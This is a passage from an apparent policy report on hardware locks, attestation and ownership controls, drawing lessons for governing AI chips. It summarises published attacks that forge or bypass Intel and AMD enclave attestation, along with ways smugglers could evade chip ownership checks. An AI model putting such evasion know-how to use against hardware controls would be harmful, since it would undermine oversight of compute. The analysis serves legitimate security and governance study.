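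Intel started five of these recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, according to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Customers can apply each new standard immediately or later. By default, their verifiers apply it after 12 months, so the standard published on February 10, 2026 becomes the default on February 10, 2027. Intel recommends a grace period because enforcing a change immediately could deny service to a large percentage of users.

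A bank can therefore refuse unpatched servers the same day, while a company that cares more about staying online allows a year for updates. During that year, that company may accept reports from machines with a publicly known flaw. A regulator of AI chips would face the same choice, but its decision would apply to every owner.

Even with a grace period, honest machines can fail attestation for several reasons.

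| Why the machine fails | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| It lacks a recent fix | Install the update, which often has to come from the server's maker |
| A setting leaves it exposed to a known flaw | Change the setting, or persuade the verifier to accept it |
| Intel no longer services the processor | Replace the processor |
| Intel has revoked its certificate because someone copied its key | Ask Intel, which has not published a clear procedure |

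One such setting is hyper-threading, which lets a processor core work on two tasks at once. Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX* (2025) recommends turning off features of this kind, which slows the processor somewhat. Owners of old processors have no similar remedy once Intel stops servicing their model. Intel then no longer checks the model for flaws, and it says that after the next recovery these processors cannot get a positive result. They still work as ordinary processors.

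### Attestation keys that leaked

In August 2018, two research teams disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in how Intel processors ran instructions ahead of time. It let ordinary software read the memory of SGX enclaves, including the one that held the attestation key. With that key, an attacker could sign a false report that a program was running safely inside an enclave.

SGX reports were anonymous at the time, so a verifier could confirm that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report but not which one. This protected users from tracking but made it hard to trace forged reports to the machine whose key had leaked. Intel corrected the flaw, raised the version number and issued new credentials.

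SGAxe, published in June 2020, again exposed attestation keys, this time from machines that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. The researchers set up a Twitter account that signed reports for anyone who asked. Intel went through the same recovery, which worked both times because new firmware could fix the vulnerability. However, a verifier had no way of knowing about reports forged before the researchers disclosed the attacks.

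Each key belongs to one processor, but a thief can use it to sign any number of false reports. An authorizer for AI chips could limit this by recording which chip signed each report, because it would easily notice hundreds of machines using one chip's identity. Chip owners would then have to give up the anonymity that Intel originally offered.

### Attacks by people who hold the server

New firmware could not fix the weakness behind three findings published in October 2025. Server enclaves protect much more memory than the earlier versions for PCs, and Intel and AMD left out some protections to make this fast enough. As a result, the same data at the same memory address always had the same encrypted form, and the processor could not detect whether encrypted data was current.

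Researchers with physical access to a server used these weaknesses to get past the encryption in two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. WireTap mainly exposed secrets, while Battering RAM mainly let an attacker alter protected data. The equipment cost about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025). Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

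Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the problem to current servers in *TEE.fail*. They report extracting keys from Intel machines with fully trusted status for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. They also ran GPU work without any protection while passing Nvidia's attestation, and presented a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as coming from their own. Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

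Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves were still not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fixes, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

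The makers had stated this limit in their technical documents. A customer of a large cloud company can reasonably rely on the company's guards and locked doors. But Chuang and colleagues found services that accepted any machine with a good attestation report, wherever it was and whoever ran it, so those services had no reason to assume the machine was physically protected. A regulator checking a suspected smuggler's AI chips would have no reason to assume this either.

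Intel could still revoke individual keys. The TEE.fail team had set up a program that signed false reports with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject those reports. A verifier still using an old list would continue to accept them. Intel also can't revoke a stolen key until someone discovers the theft, and a thief who wants to keep using the key has no reason to publish it.

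This can also harm innocent buyers. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked how to restore trust in a processor whose key had leaked, and pointed out that someone could have copied the key months or years before the current owner bought the processor second-hand. Nobody had replied by late November 2025. Raising the version number would give the processor a new key, but anyone with the same physical access could copy that one too. If Intel revoked the stolen key, the new owner's processor could still run normally but be unable to prove it was trustworthy.

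### New breaches in 2026

More breaches followed in 2026, some without physical access to the server. In April, researchers in Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that forges AMD's attestation reports using only software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In September, DDRop forged attestation reports on an up-to-date Intel TDX system after brief physical access. The hardware cost under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

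The Mior attack, disclosed in November, made a malicious virtual machine on an AMD server pass as a harmless one. The attacker needs control of the server's firmware. Under AMD's rules, an enclave should withstand an attacker with that control, so AMD could not call the attack out of scope. AMD had prepared part of the fix by August, but The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that server makers would not get the remaining firmware until December. These companies then have to pass it on to owners. A regulator that demanded the fix as soon as the flaw became public would have locked out every honest owner still waiting for it.

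AMD has become somewhat more willing to address physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes fixes the company provided for a flaw that requires physical access, even though it considered the flaw out of scope. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is also building protection into the silicon against attacks from the back of a chip. This should make direct attacks on the chip harder, but it probably won't help against weaknesses in how the processor encrypts off-chip memory.

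Attestation also does not show where a server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a customer could check a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

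Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a server is in a secure data center, according to Chuang and colleagues. Others are moving toward accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. An authorizer could likewise keep a list of accepted AI chips, but would have to update it whenever an honest owner moved or replaced one. Someone would also have to keep visiting the buildings, which remote attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

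## Locks added by manufacturers: server processors, graphics cards and trains

Activation locks and secure enclaves mostly protect the people who own or rent a device. Manufacturers also add locks for their own reasons, or to please one group of customers by restricting another. An AMD server processor can become permanently tied to the company that built the server. In 2021, Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when their owners mined cryptocurrency. In Poland, researchers reported finding software that stopped trains after visits to independent workshops, though the trains' manufacturer denies putting it there.

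### A processor that works in one company's servers

AMD's EPYC server processors fit into a socket on the motherboard, so an owner can normally move one to another machine or sell it separately. *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, a September 2020 article from the server review site ServeTheHome, describes an exception its staff found two years earlier. After they put a low-end EPYC processor into a Dell server they were testing, it would not work in their other machines. Processors that had never been in the Dell could still be moved between servers from two other makers.

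The cause was a feature called Platform Secure Boot, or PSB, whose root of trust is the security processor inside each EPYC chip. AMD explained the lock in a statement to ServeTheHome:

1. AMD ships the processor unlocked, so it can start in any maker's server.
2. Someone installs it in a server whose maker uses PSB.
3. The server sets fuses in the processor that bind it to the key with which the maker signs its firmware.
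4. From then on, the processor works only on motherboards that use the same signing key.

Locking does not require the owner's consent, so a reseller who tests an unlocked processor in the wrong server could lock it permanently.

The security reason for PSB is sound. An attacker who replaces a computer's firmware can skip Secure Boot's checks, but with PSB the processor checks the firmware first. Dell said it had turned PSB on because firmware attacks were becoming more sophisticated and were hard to remove. One of the article's readers defended fuses, arguing that a switch would be weaker because an insider could turn the protection off.

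However, the key can be kept outside the processor. The server maker HPE first told ServeTheHome that it used AMD's feature, but corrected this after the article appeared. HPE puts its fused key in a management chip of its own design, and the processors it ships still work in other companies' servers. Another reader pointed out that Intel's Boot Guard also keeps the fingerprint of the maker's key in a separate chip, soldered to the motherboard. These designs may not resist every attack equally well, but they attach the lock to a part that few people resell separately.

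### Who pays for the fuses

The first buyer of a server loses little from PSB. Dell acknowledged that its processors would work only in other Dell PowerEdge servers, but called moving them elsewhere "a rather limited use case" for customers disposing of old equipment. A reader who bought Dell servers new agreed, and did not care what happened to the chips afterward. Another replied that a lower resale price also costs the first owner money, because companies count on resale value when they budget for a server.

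The lock can harm a processor's second owner more than its first. Servers built for the largest data centers often won't run in an ordinary building, so recyclers remove the processors and sell them for use in other machines. Some companies also buy a server with a cheap processor, swap in a better one from a reseller, and sell the original. A locked processor looks exactly like an unlocked one, so the buyer may not discover the lock until the new machine fails to start. ServeTheHome recommended recording which machine each processor came from, but noted that the used-hardware trade did not keep such records.

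Customers had not been told much about the lock either. ServeTheHome's staff assumed that salespeople explained it, until many readers wrote that they had never heard of it. HPE's correction suggests that even a large server maker could be confused about which processors it was locking.

Nobody can undo the lock, because neither AMD nor the server maker can restore a fuse. An owner whose motherboard fails can replace it with another that uses the same key, usually one from the same company. But ServeTheHome warned that a maker could use different keys for different large customers on otherwise identical boards. If a maker went out of business or lost its key, its existing servers would keep running, but nobody could sign a security fix for their firmware. If a thief copied the key, replacing it would be as hard as replacing the Boot Guard keys that leaked from MSI.

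The practice spread to smaller computers. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* began with a buyer of several Lenovo workstations who found that their processors would not work in other brands' computers. Lenovo later brought the lock to desktop PCs with AMD's Ryzen Pro processors, according to the site's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*. The site's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* reported small desktops whose processors were locked at the factory.

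ServeTheHome suggested a second permanent setting that would unlock a processor but bar it from any server that requires secure firmware. A home user could then buy it cheaply, and a bank would know to avoid it, especially if the setting left a visible mark. This could work for PSB, because AMD and Dell are not trying to keep anyone in particular from using the processor. It would not work for an export lock on an AI chip, because a smuggler could still use the unlocked chip in any server that doesn't require secure firmware.

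### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's 2021 lock is the nearest public precedent for restricting a GPU by what its owner computes. People were then buying graphics cards in large numbers to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them to repeat a particular calculation, and gamers could not find cards in shops. In February, Nvidia announced that its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The company wanted more cards to "end up in the hands of gamers," according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021).

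Nvidia had a commercial interest as well. TechPowerUp reported that the company announced the limit alongside a new line of mining processors without video outputs. Miners who bought these would leave more graphics cards for gamers, but would be unable to resell them to gamers when mining was no longer profitable.

Buyers knew about the limit, because Nvidia announced it a week before the card went on sale, but they had less reason to believe what the company said about how hard it was to remove. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround* (2021), Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software through which an operating system controls a device), the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. Nvidia releases new drivers for its cards every few weeks.

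Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver for software developers that lacked the complete mining limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that the German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase first reported the problem after noticing that their cards were mining at full speed. Del Rizzo confirmed in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver contained code meant for internal development, which removed the limit "in some configurations."

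This was a developers' tool that reached the public by accident, like the Secure Boot policy file that Microsoft left on devices it sold. A handshake can help confirm that a driver comes from Nvidia, but it offers no protection when Nvidia's own driver leaves out the limit. AnandTech concluded that such a system is only as strong as its weakest part.

Nvidia took the driver off its website, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reported, but people had already downloaded it. Only Nvidia could repair the lock, and it could do so properly only on new cards. In May 2021, it began shipping revised RTX 3060s that required a newer driver, and it added the limit to new versions of several other models, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate." Owners of the earlier RTX 3060s could keep using the faulty driver.

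Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* raised concerns about the precedent of a manufacturer deliberately limiting hardware that its customers had bought. The limit was mild, however, because it did not affect games and would have slowed, rather than stopped, a program that the card mistook for mining.

### Extortion over the limit

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and said it had copied about a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish files about Nvidia's hardware unless the company issued new firmware that removed the mining limit from all its RTX 30 series cards. The group later demanded that Nvidia also make its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employees' login details and confidential company information, but it did not remove the limit.

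Lapsus$ published some of the data, including two certificates that Nvidia had once used to sign software. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. Criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware as Nvidia software, so a theft connected with a lock on miners also put Windows users who had never mined at risk.

The extortion also shows that when a maker can remove a lock by an update, an attacker can try to pressure the maker into unlocking every device instead of defeating the lock on each one. The profits from mining were enough to attract a criminal group, and a government that wanted restricted AI chips would have far more money and patience. An authorizer could reduce this danger by ensuring that no single company can unlock every device, but it would then be slower to help owners after a faulty update.

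By the summer of 2021, mining software could get limited cards to about 70% of their full speed. In May 2022, a company that runs a marketplace for miners released software that brought most of them to 100%. The lock had lasted a little over a year from its announcement, or less than a month if the driver Nvidia released by mistake counts as breaking it.

In September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that does not need miners, and the limit lost its purpose. Users found that a driver Nvidia released the following month no longer applied it, so owners got back the full performance of their cards.

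It is not clear how much the limit helped gamers. Tom's Guide doubted that removing it would change the supply much, because the RTX 3060 had sold out instantly even with the limit.

Ethereum mining was a fairly easy target for Nvidia's limiter because it was a single published calculation that few other programs resembled, and the limit did not need to cover other cryptocurrencies. Training an AI model uses much the same arithmetic as running one, and much scientific computing is similar, so a limit on AI training would probably block more honest work by mistake. However, Nvidia built its limiter for a consumer product and had little reason to spend heavily on it. Its failure is weak evidence about a lock built into an AI chip from the start, including one that requires a license in the chip's firmware, but better evidence about how a company can undo its own lock.

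### Trains that would not restart

In 2017, the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls electric trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. Four years later the trains were due for a major inspection. Newag bid for the work, but the railway chose an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). Price was the only criterion, according to Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?"), which gives the company's side of the dispute.

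SPS had 60 working days to inspect each train. Seven months after signing the contract, it could not start the trains it had serviced. In June 2022, the Polish trade publication Rynek Kolejowy reported mysterious faults in four of them, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*.

RAILTARGET reports that SPS tried to use a working train to tow one of the stuck trains out of the workshop, but the working train also stopped when workers coupled the two. Another Impuls would not start at a workshop in Szczecin. More than half of the trains were soon out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day.

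Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. The railway and SPS each asked Newag what it would charge to get trains running again. Newag asked SPS for more information, then asked for the train so that it could examine it at its factory in Nowy Sącz. It also accused SPS of interfering with the train's software, which SPS denied. For an honest operator, recovery therefore depended on Newag, which had lost the maintenance contract.

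SPS instead hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. An SPS employee had found the group by searching online for Polish hackers, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023).

### What the researchers reported

Dragon Sector examined the software on the trains' control computers and reported that it contained deliberate locks. *Newag admits*, Woźniak's 2024 article for the Polish news site OKO.press, describes several conditions that triggered them. Some trains locked when their satellite positioning placed them in areas that included independent workshops. Another trigger was standing still for more than 21 days, which is likely during a long inspection. One train locked itself on November 21 and December 21 each year, and each time started working again on the first day of the next month. An independent workshop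 had planned to service that train in November 2021.

The researchers also reported that an undocumented sequence of actions in the driver's cab released the lock on some trains. The sequence was a backdoor under the definition used here, because the trains' owners did not know about it. Anyone who knew the sequence could have got a stopped train moving without explaining why it had stopped.

Dragon Sector got most of the affected trains running again without changing the installed software. Changed software would have needed new certification before the trains could lawfully return to public tracks. The researchers left alone the train that locked by date because they could not repair it without changing the software. The certification rule is meant to protect passengers, but it also kept the railway from having someone else remove the reported lock without recertifying the software.

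Newag denies that it ever added anything designed to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that breakdowns hurt its business, because maintenance makes up only about 5% of that business and it sells new trains on their reputation for reliability. It also warns that unauthorized changes to a train's control system endanger passengers, and it accuses SPS of fitting wheels and brake discs on other jobs that did not match the technical documentation. This would be serious if true, but a lock triggered by location or date would work the same way regardless of the quality of a workshop's repairs.

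Poland's national computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions credible. An official from another railway told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with these trains. Woźniak reports that Newag's spokesman wrote in April 2024 that no such function existed in the company's source code. The spokesman also passed on a theory that the hackers had caused the faults by altering the software, but Newag later stated in its lawsuit that nobody had installed modified software during Dragon Sector's work.

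Woźniak sides with the researchers, but the contradiction he found is still a problem for that theory. The trains had also begun to fail before SPS hired Dragon Sector. The reported conditions explain the pattern of failures much better than chance does, but they do not by themselves prove who wrote the code or what that person intended.

### Complaints, a lawsuit and the missing license

The dispute has kept prosecutors, regulators and at least one court busy. Newag's white paper is the source for the events before 2024.

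| Date | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Prosecutors in Nowy Sącz | Newag reported suspected tampering with a train's distance records, and the case moved to two other offices |
| August to October 2022 | UOKiK, the competition authority | SPS complained about Newag; Newag says the authority declined to open a case |
| April 2023 | Internal security and military counterintelligence agencies | Newag reported interference with the trains' control systems |
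| October 2023 | Prosecutors in Nowy Sącz | The internal security agency reported a suspected crime after Newag's complaint |
| December 2023 | The same two agencies | Newag complained that the researchers were publishing instructions for hacking trains |
| August 2024 | A court in Warsaw | The first hearing took place in Newag's suit against SPS and the researchers |

According to Newag, UOKiK treated the dispute as a civil matter that arose because the railway had not secured access to the control system. UOKiK had already received a report listing the locations where trains locked, but it made its decision more than a year before the researchers presented their findings publicly.

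Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, reported that the suit alleged defamation and copyright infringement. Newag demanded almost 6 million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing it asked for a closed trial, which the judge refused. Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer at the Stefan Batory Foundation, told Woźniak that the case might be a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to discourage public debate. Newag's accounts for 2025, signed in April 2026, do not show the suit's status, as their note on court cases describes only disputes over land (Newag (2026)).

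Much of the copyright case depends on what counts as a repair. To study the software, the researchers had to copy it and translate it into a form people can read, and neither they nor SPS had a license from Newag. In an earlier Belgian case, the European Union's Court of Justice held that the lawful purchaser of a program may do this to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't help the researchers because they corrected no error in its software, and that the railway never held a license for the control software.

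Woźniak replies that a train that won't move is broken to its operator, and that nobody could have known what to change without first studying the software. This seems the more sensible reading of "repair," although the court may still decide the case on the license. A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI chip's lock could face a similar suit. A law that requires such locks could protect researchers in advance, and would also need to set rules for reporting a flaw without publishing a bypass.

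Unlike the reported train locks, proposed location checks for AI chips would be known to buyers. Buyers would still need a way to challenge a mistaken result without relying entirely on the chip's maker, particularly if the maker also sells repairs or replacements.

Both sides in Poland agree that a railway should settle access to software when it buys its trains. Newag says the country's rail regulator had repeatedly told operators to do so. Woźniak would go further and require public buyers to obtain the source code, full documentation and a license that lets outside workshops modify the software. Koleje Dolnośląskie would have had the most bargaining power before it signed the purchase contract, while Newag was still trying to sell it the trains.

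## Security chips with a written procedure for changing owners

Some owners of EPYC processors learned about AMD's lock only when a processor failed to start in another server. The developers of OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, published in advance how a chip changes owners, what happens when it needs repair and how it is retired. OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip, and Caliptra is a block that companies build into larger chips, including data center GPUs.

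### The chip's creator and its owner

OpenTitan distinguishes a chip's creator, the company that makes it and gives it an identity, from its owner, who decides what software it runs. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the creator signs the first updatable firmware to run, and the owner signs the software that starts after it. The owner has to trust the creator, because the creator's firmware runs before the owner's software and checks the owner's signature.

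According to Open Se Cura's documentation, a buyer can confirm that a chip is genuine by checking a certificate tied to the chip's creator. The chip then creates a separate identity for each owner, so attestation can show who controls it. Ownership here means holding the right keys, which does not prove lawful possession.

### From testing to scrap

OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes the states a chip can pass through. The chip records its progress in memory it can write only once, so it cannot return to an earlier state.

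| State | Purpose | Debug access | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip | None | Test, scrap |
| Test | Factory testing, with a locked version for transport | Full when unlocked | Development, production, production end, repair, scrap |
| Development | Writing software for the chip | Partial | Repair, scrap |
| Production | Normal use | None | Repair, scrap |
| Production end | Normal use with no repair access | None | Scrap |
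| Repair | Finding out why a chip failed | Full | Scrap |
| Scrap | Disposal | None | None |

Debug access lets an engineer read a chip's memory and control its processor, which helps diagnose faults but can also be used to steal secrets. OpenTitan's designers chose not to allow temporary debugging in production because an outsider could take over the chip without the processor detecting it. To diagnose a failed production chip, the creator has to move it permanently into the repair state.

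That requires a token, a secret value that is different for each chip. A leaked token therefore exposes only one chip, unlike a leak of Dell's shared calculation. But the creator holds all the tokens, so without further protection it could put a customer's chip into repair, read its keys and impersonate the customer.

OpenTitan prevents this by making the owner's secrets unrecoverable. The hardware erases everything the owner stored in the chip's flash memory, and confirms the erasure, before it allows the change of state. The chip also computes its keys partly from its current state:

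key = derive(chip secrets, life-cycle state, other inputs)

In the repair state, the same secrets produce different keys. Data that the owner encrypted with the old keys therefore stays unreadable, even to the creator. The chip can't return to the production state, so nobody can regenerate the old keys.

Clearing a TPM also destroys keys, but the TPM can then be used again. An OpenTitan owner who sends in a chip for repair loses the secrets and can no longer use that chip in production, and gets at most a diagnosis and a replacement.

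A chip in the production-end state never accepts a repair token. This prevents a thief who has all of the creator's tokens from opening the chip, but it also prevents the creator from finding out why a chip failed. The creator has to choose between the two production states at the factory. A bank that stores valuable keys might want the production-end state, while a company running 100,000 chips would probably want the other one, so that it can learn why some of them are failing.

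Scrapping a chip requires neither a token nor the owner's consent, but OpenTitan's response to a suspected attack is temporary. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, a serious alert puts the chip into a state that behaves like scrap, and according to OpenTitan's older documentation, turning the power off and on restores it. After a false alarm, the owner therefore only has to restart the chip, whereas the sealed enclosures that Ansari describes would destroy it. However, an attacker can also restart the chip and try again.

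### How an owner sells a chip

OpenTitan's original procedure for changing owners has five steps:

1. The seller erases any secrets on the chip and signs a command that unlocks it.
2. The buyer creates new keys and sends the public halves to the seller.
3. The seller, or the creator, signs the buyer's public keys.
4. The chip checks this signature, erases the seller's remaining code and data, generates a new owner secret and stores the buyer's keys.
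5. The chip starts the buyer's software and, if the signature is valid, disables the seller's keys.

The unlock command contains a random number tied to one chip and one period of ownership, so nobody can reuse the command on another chip or after the sale. The seller's keys stay on the chip until the buyer's software has started, so a damaged key does not leave the chip without an owner.

A seller who doesn't have a buyer can return the unlocked chip to the creator, which can later sign the keys of whoever buys it. The creator cannot unlock a chip that is still locked to an owner. If that owner has gone out of business or lost the unlock key, the chip can keep running software the owner has already signed, but nobody can transfer it. The creator can still move it to the repair state, which ends its production life. Some versions of the chip don't allow transfers at all.

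A newer draft from OpenTitan is meant to let owners transfer chips "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer". It gives the owner several keys with different powers. The most important, the owner key, can stay offline in a hardened device that requires several people to approve its use. The owner can use a separate unlock key for routine work and restrict it so that it cannot transfer the chip to anyone else. In some settings, the owner key alone can authorize a replacement unlock key, so the owner can recover from losing the unlock key.

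The draft also lets the seller either name the buyer's key in the unlock command or release the chip to anyone. An open release suits a company that sends old servers to a recycler, but anyone who gets hold of the chip on the way can claim it.

One failure still requires repair by the company responsible for that version of the chip. The draft calls it a "nearly-fatal error state," in which the chip has no owner and cannot accept one.

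### Caliptra's owner keys

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, requires both the chip's maker and its owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. A chip can store a fingerprint of the owner's key in fuses and refuse firmware that lacks that owner's signature. Without the fingerprint, the chip accepts whichever owner key comes with the firmware and reports that key in its attestation.

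The maker can prepare up to four signing keys of the main type and use fuses to revoke any that leak. Unlike the makers affected by the Boot Guard leaks, it can then move to the next key without replacing the hardware.

Fusing the owner's key into a chip ties the chip to one owner, much as AMD's PSB ties a processor to one server maker. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* argues that this prevents secure resale and sends usable servers to landfill. The project is therefore adopting a procedure from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data center hardware. Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, wrote the specification for the procedure.

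The owner can install one public key for checking firmware and another for authorizing later changes. The keys can be temporary and disappear when the power goes off, or the owner can lock them to the chip. An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can install only the second key, which stops anyone else from claiming the chip.

Technical documentation from CHIPS Alliance explains how Caliptra does this without fusing the owner's key. The owner's public keys go into a record in ordinary flash memory, and the chip seals the record with a key that it computes from its own secret and a counter made of fuses:

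record key = derive(chip secret, counter)

The counter is odd while an owner has the chip locked and even otherwise. Suppose a new chip's counter is at 0. The first owner raises it to 1 by locking the chip, and later to 2 by unlocking the chip for sale. The buyer then locks the chip, which raises the counter to 3. If someone now puts the first owner's record back, the chip rejects it, because that record was valid only at 1. A record copied from another chip also fails, because each chip has a different secret.

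Each owner uses up two fuse bits. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, 64 bits allow 32 cycles of locking and unlocking, and the default of 256 bits allows 128 cycles. Once the bits run out, the chip accepts only temporary owners. Even 32 cycles should be plenty for a server that changes hands every few years.

### When the owner's keys are gone

Hillier and Zhang wanted a chip to be repairable without its current owner's permission, because owners make mistakes and lose keys. Their specification lets the maker override the owner by signing a random challenge that the chip generates, and the chip then has no owner. The maker's private key can reset the ownership of every chip that trusts it, and CHIPS Alliance calls it the most privileged key in the system.

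A maker may let owners refuse the override when they lock a chip. Hillier and Zhang warn that owners who refuse it could end up with devices that nobody can unlock. Dell's customers face the same choice with BIOS recovery passwords. However, the specification allows makers not to offer this choice. An override that the owner cannot refuse is a backdoor under the definition used here, even though its design is public.

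If only the ownership record is damaged, the owner can restore it without the maker's help. According to CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*, the server's management controller, a small computer that manages the rest of the machine, can send the chip a backup copy. Restoring the record this way uses no fuses. The record contains public keys, so a thief who copies the backup can't use it to sign anything.

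### Restoring damaged firmware

The Open Compute Project has a separate standard for chips whose firmware is too damaged to accept an ordinary update. According to Joseph's *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (2025), it provides a way to detect this condition and restore the device in two stages. A small initial firmware image gets the device running well enough to accept the rest. Antmicro's *Recovery flow* describes one implementation, in which the server's management controller sends the recovery image.

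Caliptra 2.0 can use this interface every time the chip starts, not only after a failure. The management controller sends the firmware, and Caliptra checks the signatures before running it. This design is good because a fault in the recovery path would show up during ordinary use instead of in an emergency. The controller can also send a corrected version, so the chip does not have to fall back on old firmware with a known flaw.

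Firmware recovery does not replace a lost owner key. If the chip is locked to an owner, the replacement firmware also needs that owner's signature.

Caliptra permits more debugging than OpenTitan. Chips in production can accept signed requests for up to eight levels of debug access, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. Caliptra clears its working secrets before debugging begins, and the chip must fully restart to return to a secure state.

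### Adoption and outside review

According to the July 2025 revision of Caliptra's specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to including Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD has committed to including it in its server chips. These plans cover much of the cloud market, but they do not show how many chips with Caliptra are in service in 2026.

Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, to assess Caliptra in August and September 2023 under the Open Compute Project's security review program, before Caliptra's first official release in March 2024. The review could not test the ownership procedure, which relies on components that the project added later, in version 2.0. Publishing a design makes it easier for outsiders to find flaws, but it is not evidence that anyone has looked for them in the ownership procedure.

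### Lost keys and false claims

The two designs respond differently to an honest owner's mistake and to a thief.

| What happens | OpenTitan | Open Compute procedure in Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| The owner loses the key that signs software | The owner's other keys can authorize a new one | The owner's other key can authorize a new one |
| The owner loses every key | The chip runs its existing software, but nobody can transfer it | The maker can reset ownership, unless the chip lacks the override or the owner refused it |
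| A thief takes a locked chip without its keys | The thief cannot install other software | The thief has to deceive the maker or steal its override key |
| A thief also has the unlock key | The thief can transfer the chip, unless the owner restricted the key | The thief can release the chip and claim it |
| A thief intercepts a new chip | The thief needs the seller's or creator's signature, unless the seller released the chip to anyone | The thief can claim the chip by installing keys first |

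Hillier and Zhang accepted the risk of interception because requiring a signature for every sale would be slow and complicated for companies that buy chips in bulk. They rely on attestation to reveal the wrong owner and on the maker's override to undo the theft.

The override raises the same problem as the recovery desk, because the specification defines the signature that the chip needs but leaves the maker to decide who should get one. A maker that receives the chip for repair can at least check the chip's identity against sales records and theft reports, which are better evidence than a photograph of a receipt, and can keep the chip until it finishes checking. If the maker answered challenges remotely, honest owners would regain control of their chips sooner, but the maker could no longer hold the chip during the check.

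Caliptra also offers some protection against a thief who copied a chip's secret before delivery. The owner can burn new random data into spare fuses, which gives the chip an identity that the thief can't calculate. The chip has only a few slots for this data, so a second-hand buyer may find them all used.

These designs would need changes before they could enforce rules about AI chips. They control which software a chip runs, not who uses it. A thief who steals a whole server, including the owner's signed firmware, may be able to run it unchanged. Hillier and Zhang's design also lets each owner set the minimum firmware version. That minimum returns to the maker's baseline when the chip changes owners. A lock on an AI chip would need a minimum that no change of owner could lower.

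OpenTitan has an option for the creator to approve a new owner, which is closer to what an export rule would require. A regulator could require the creator's signature for every resale and make the creator check each buyer. But a smuggler could hand over the owner's keys along with the chips, or sell the shell company that holds both, and the chips would record no change of owner.

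## Licenses and off-switches proposed for AI chips

OpenTitan and Caliptra let owners control what software a chip runs, whereas a license would let someone else control whether an AI chip runs at all. In January 2024, CNAS and RAND, an American research organization, each outlined a chip that depends on a license its owner has to keep renewing. James Petrie turned the idea into two detailed designs. The first, from 2024, is new firmware for existing chips, and the second, from 2025, adds thousands of small circuits to future chips. Petrie now develops hardware off-switches at the Future of Life Institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie*.

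### A license that a chip can check offline

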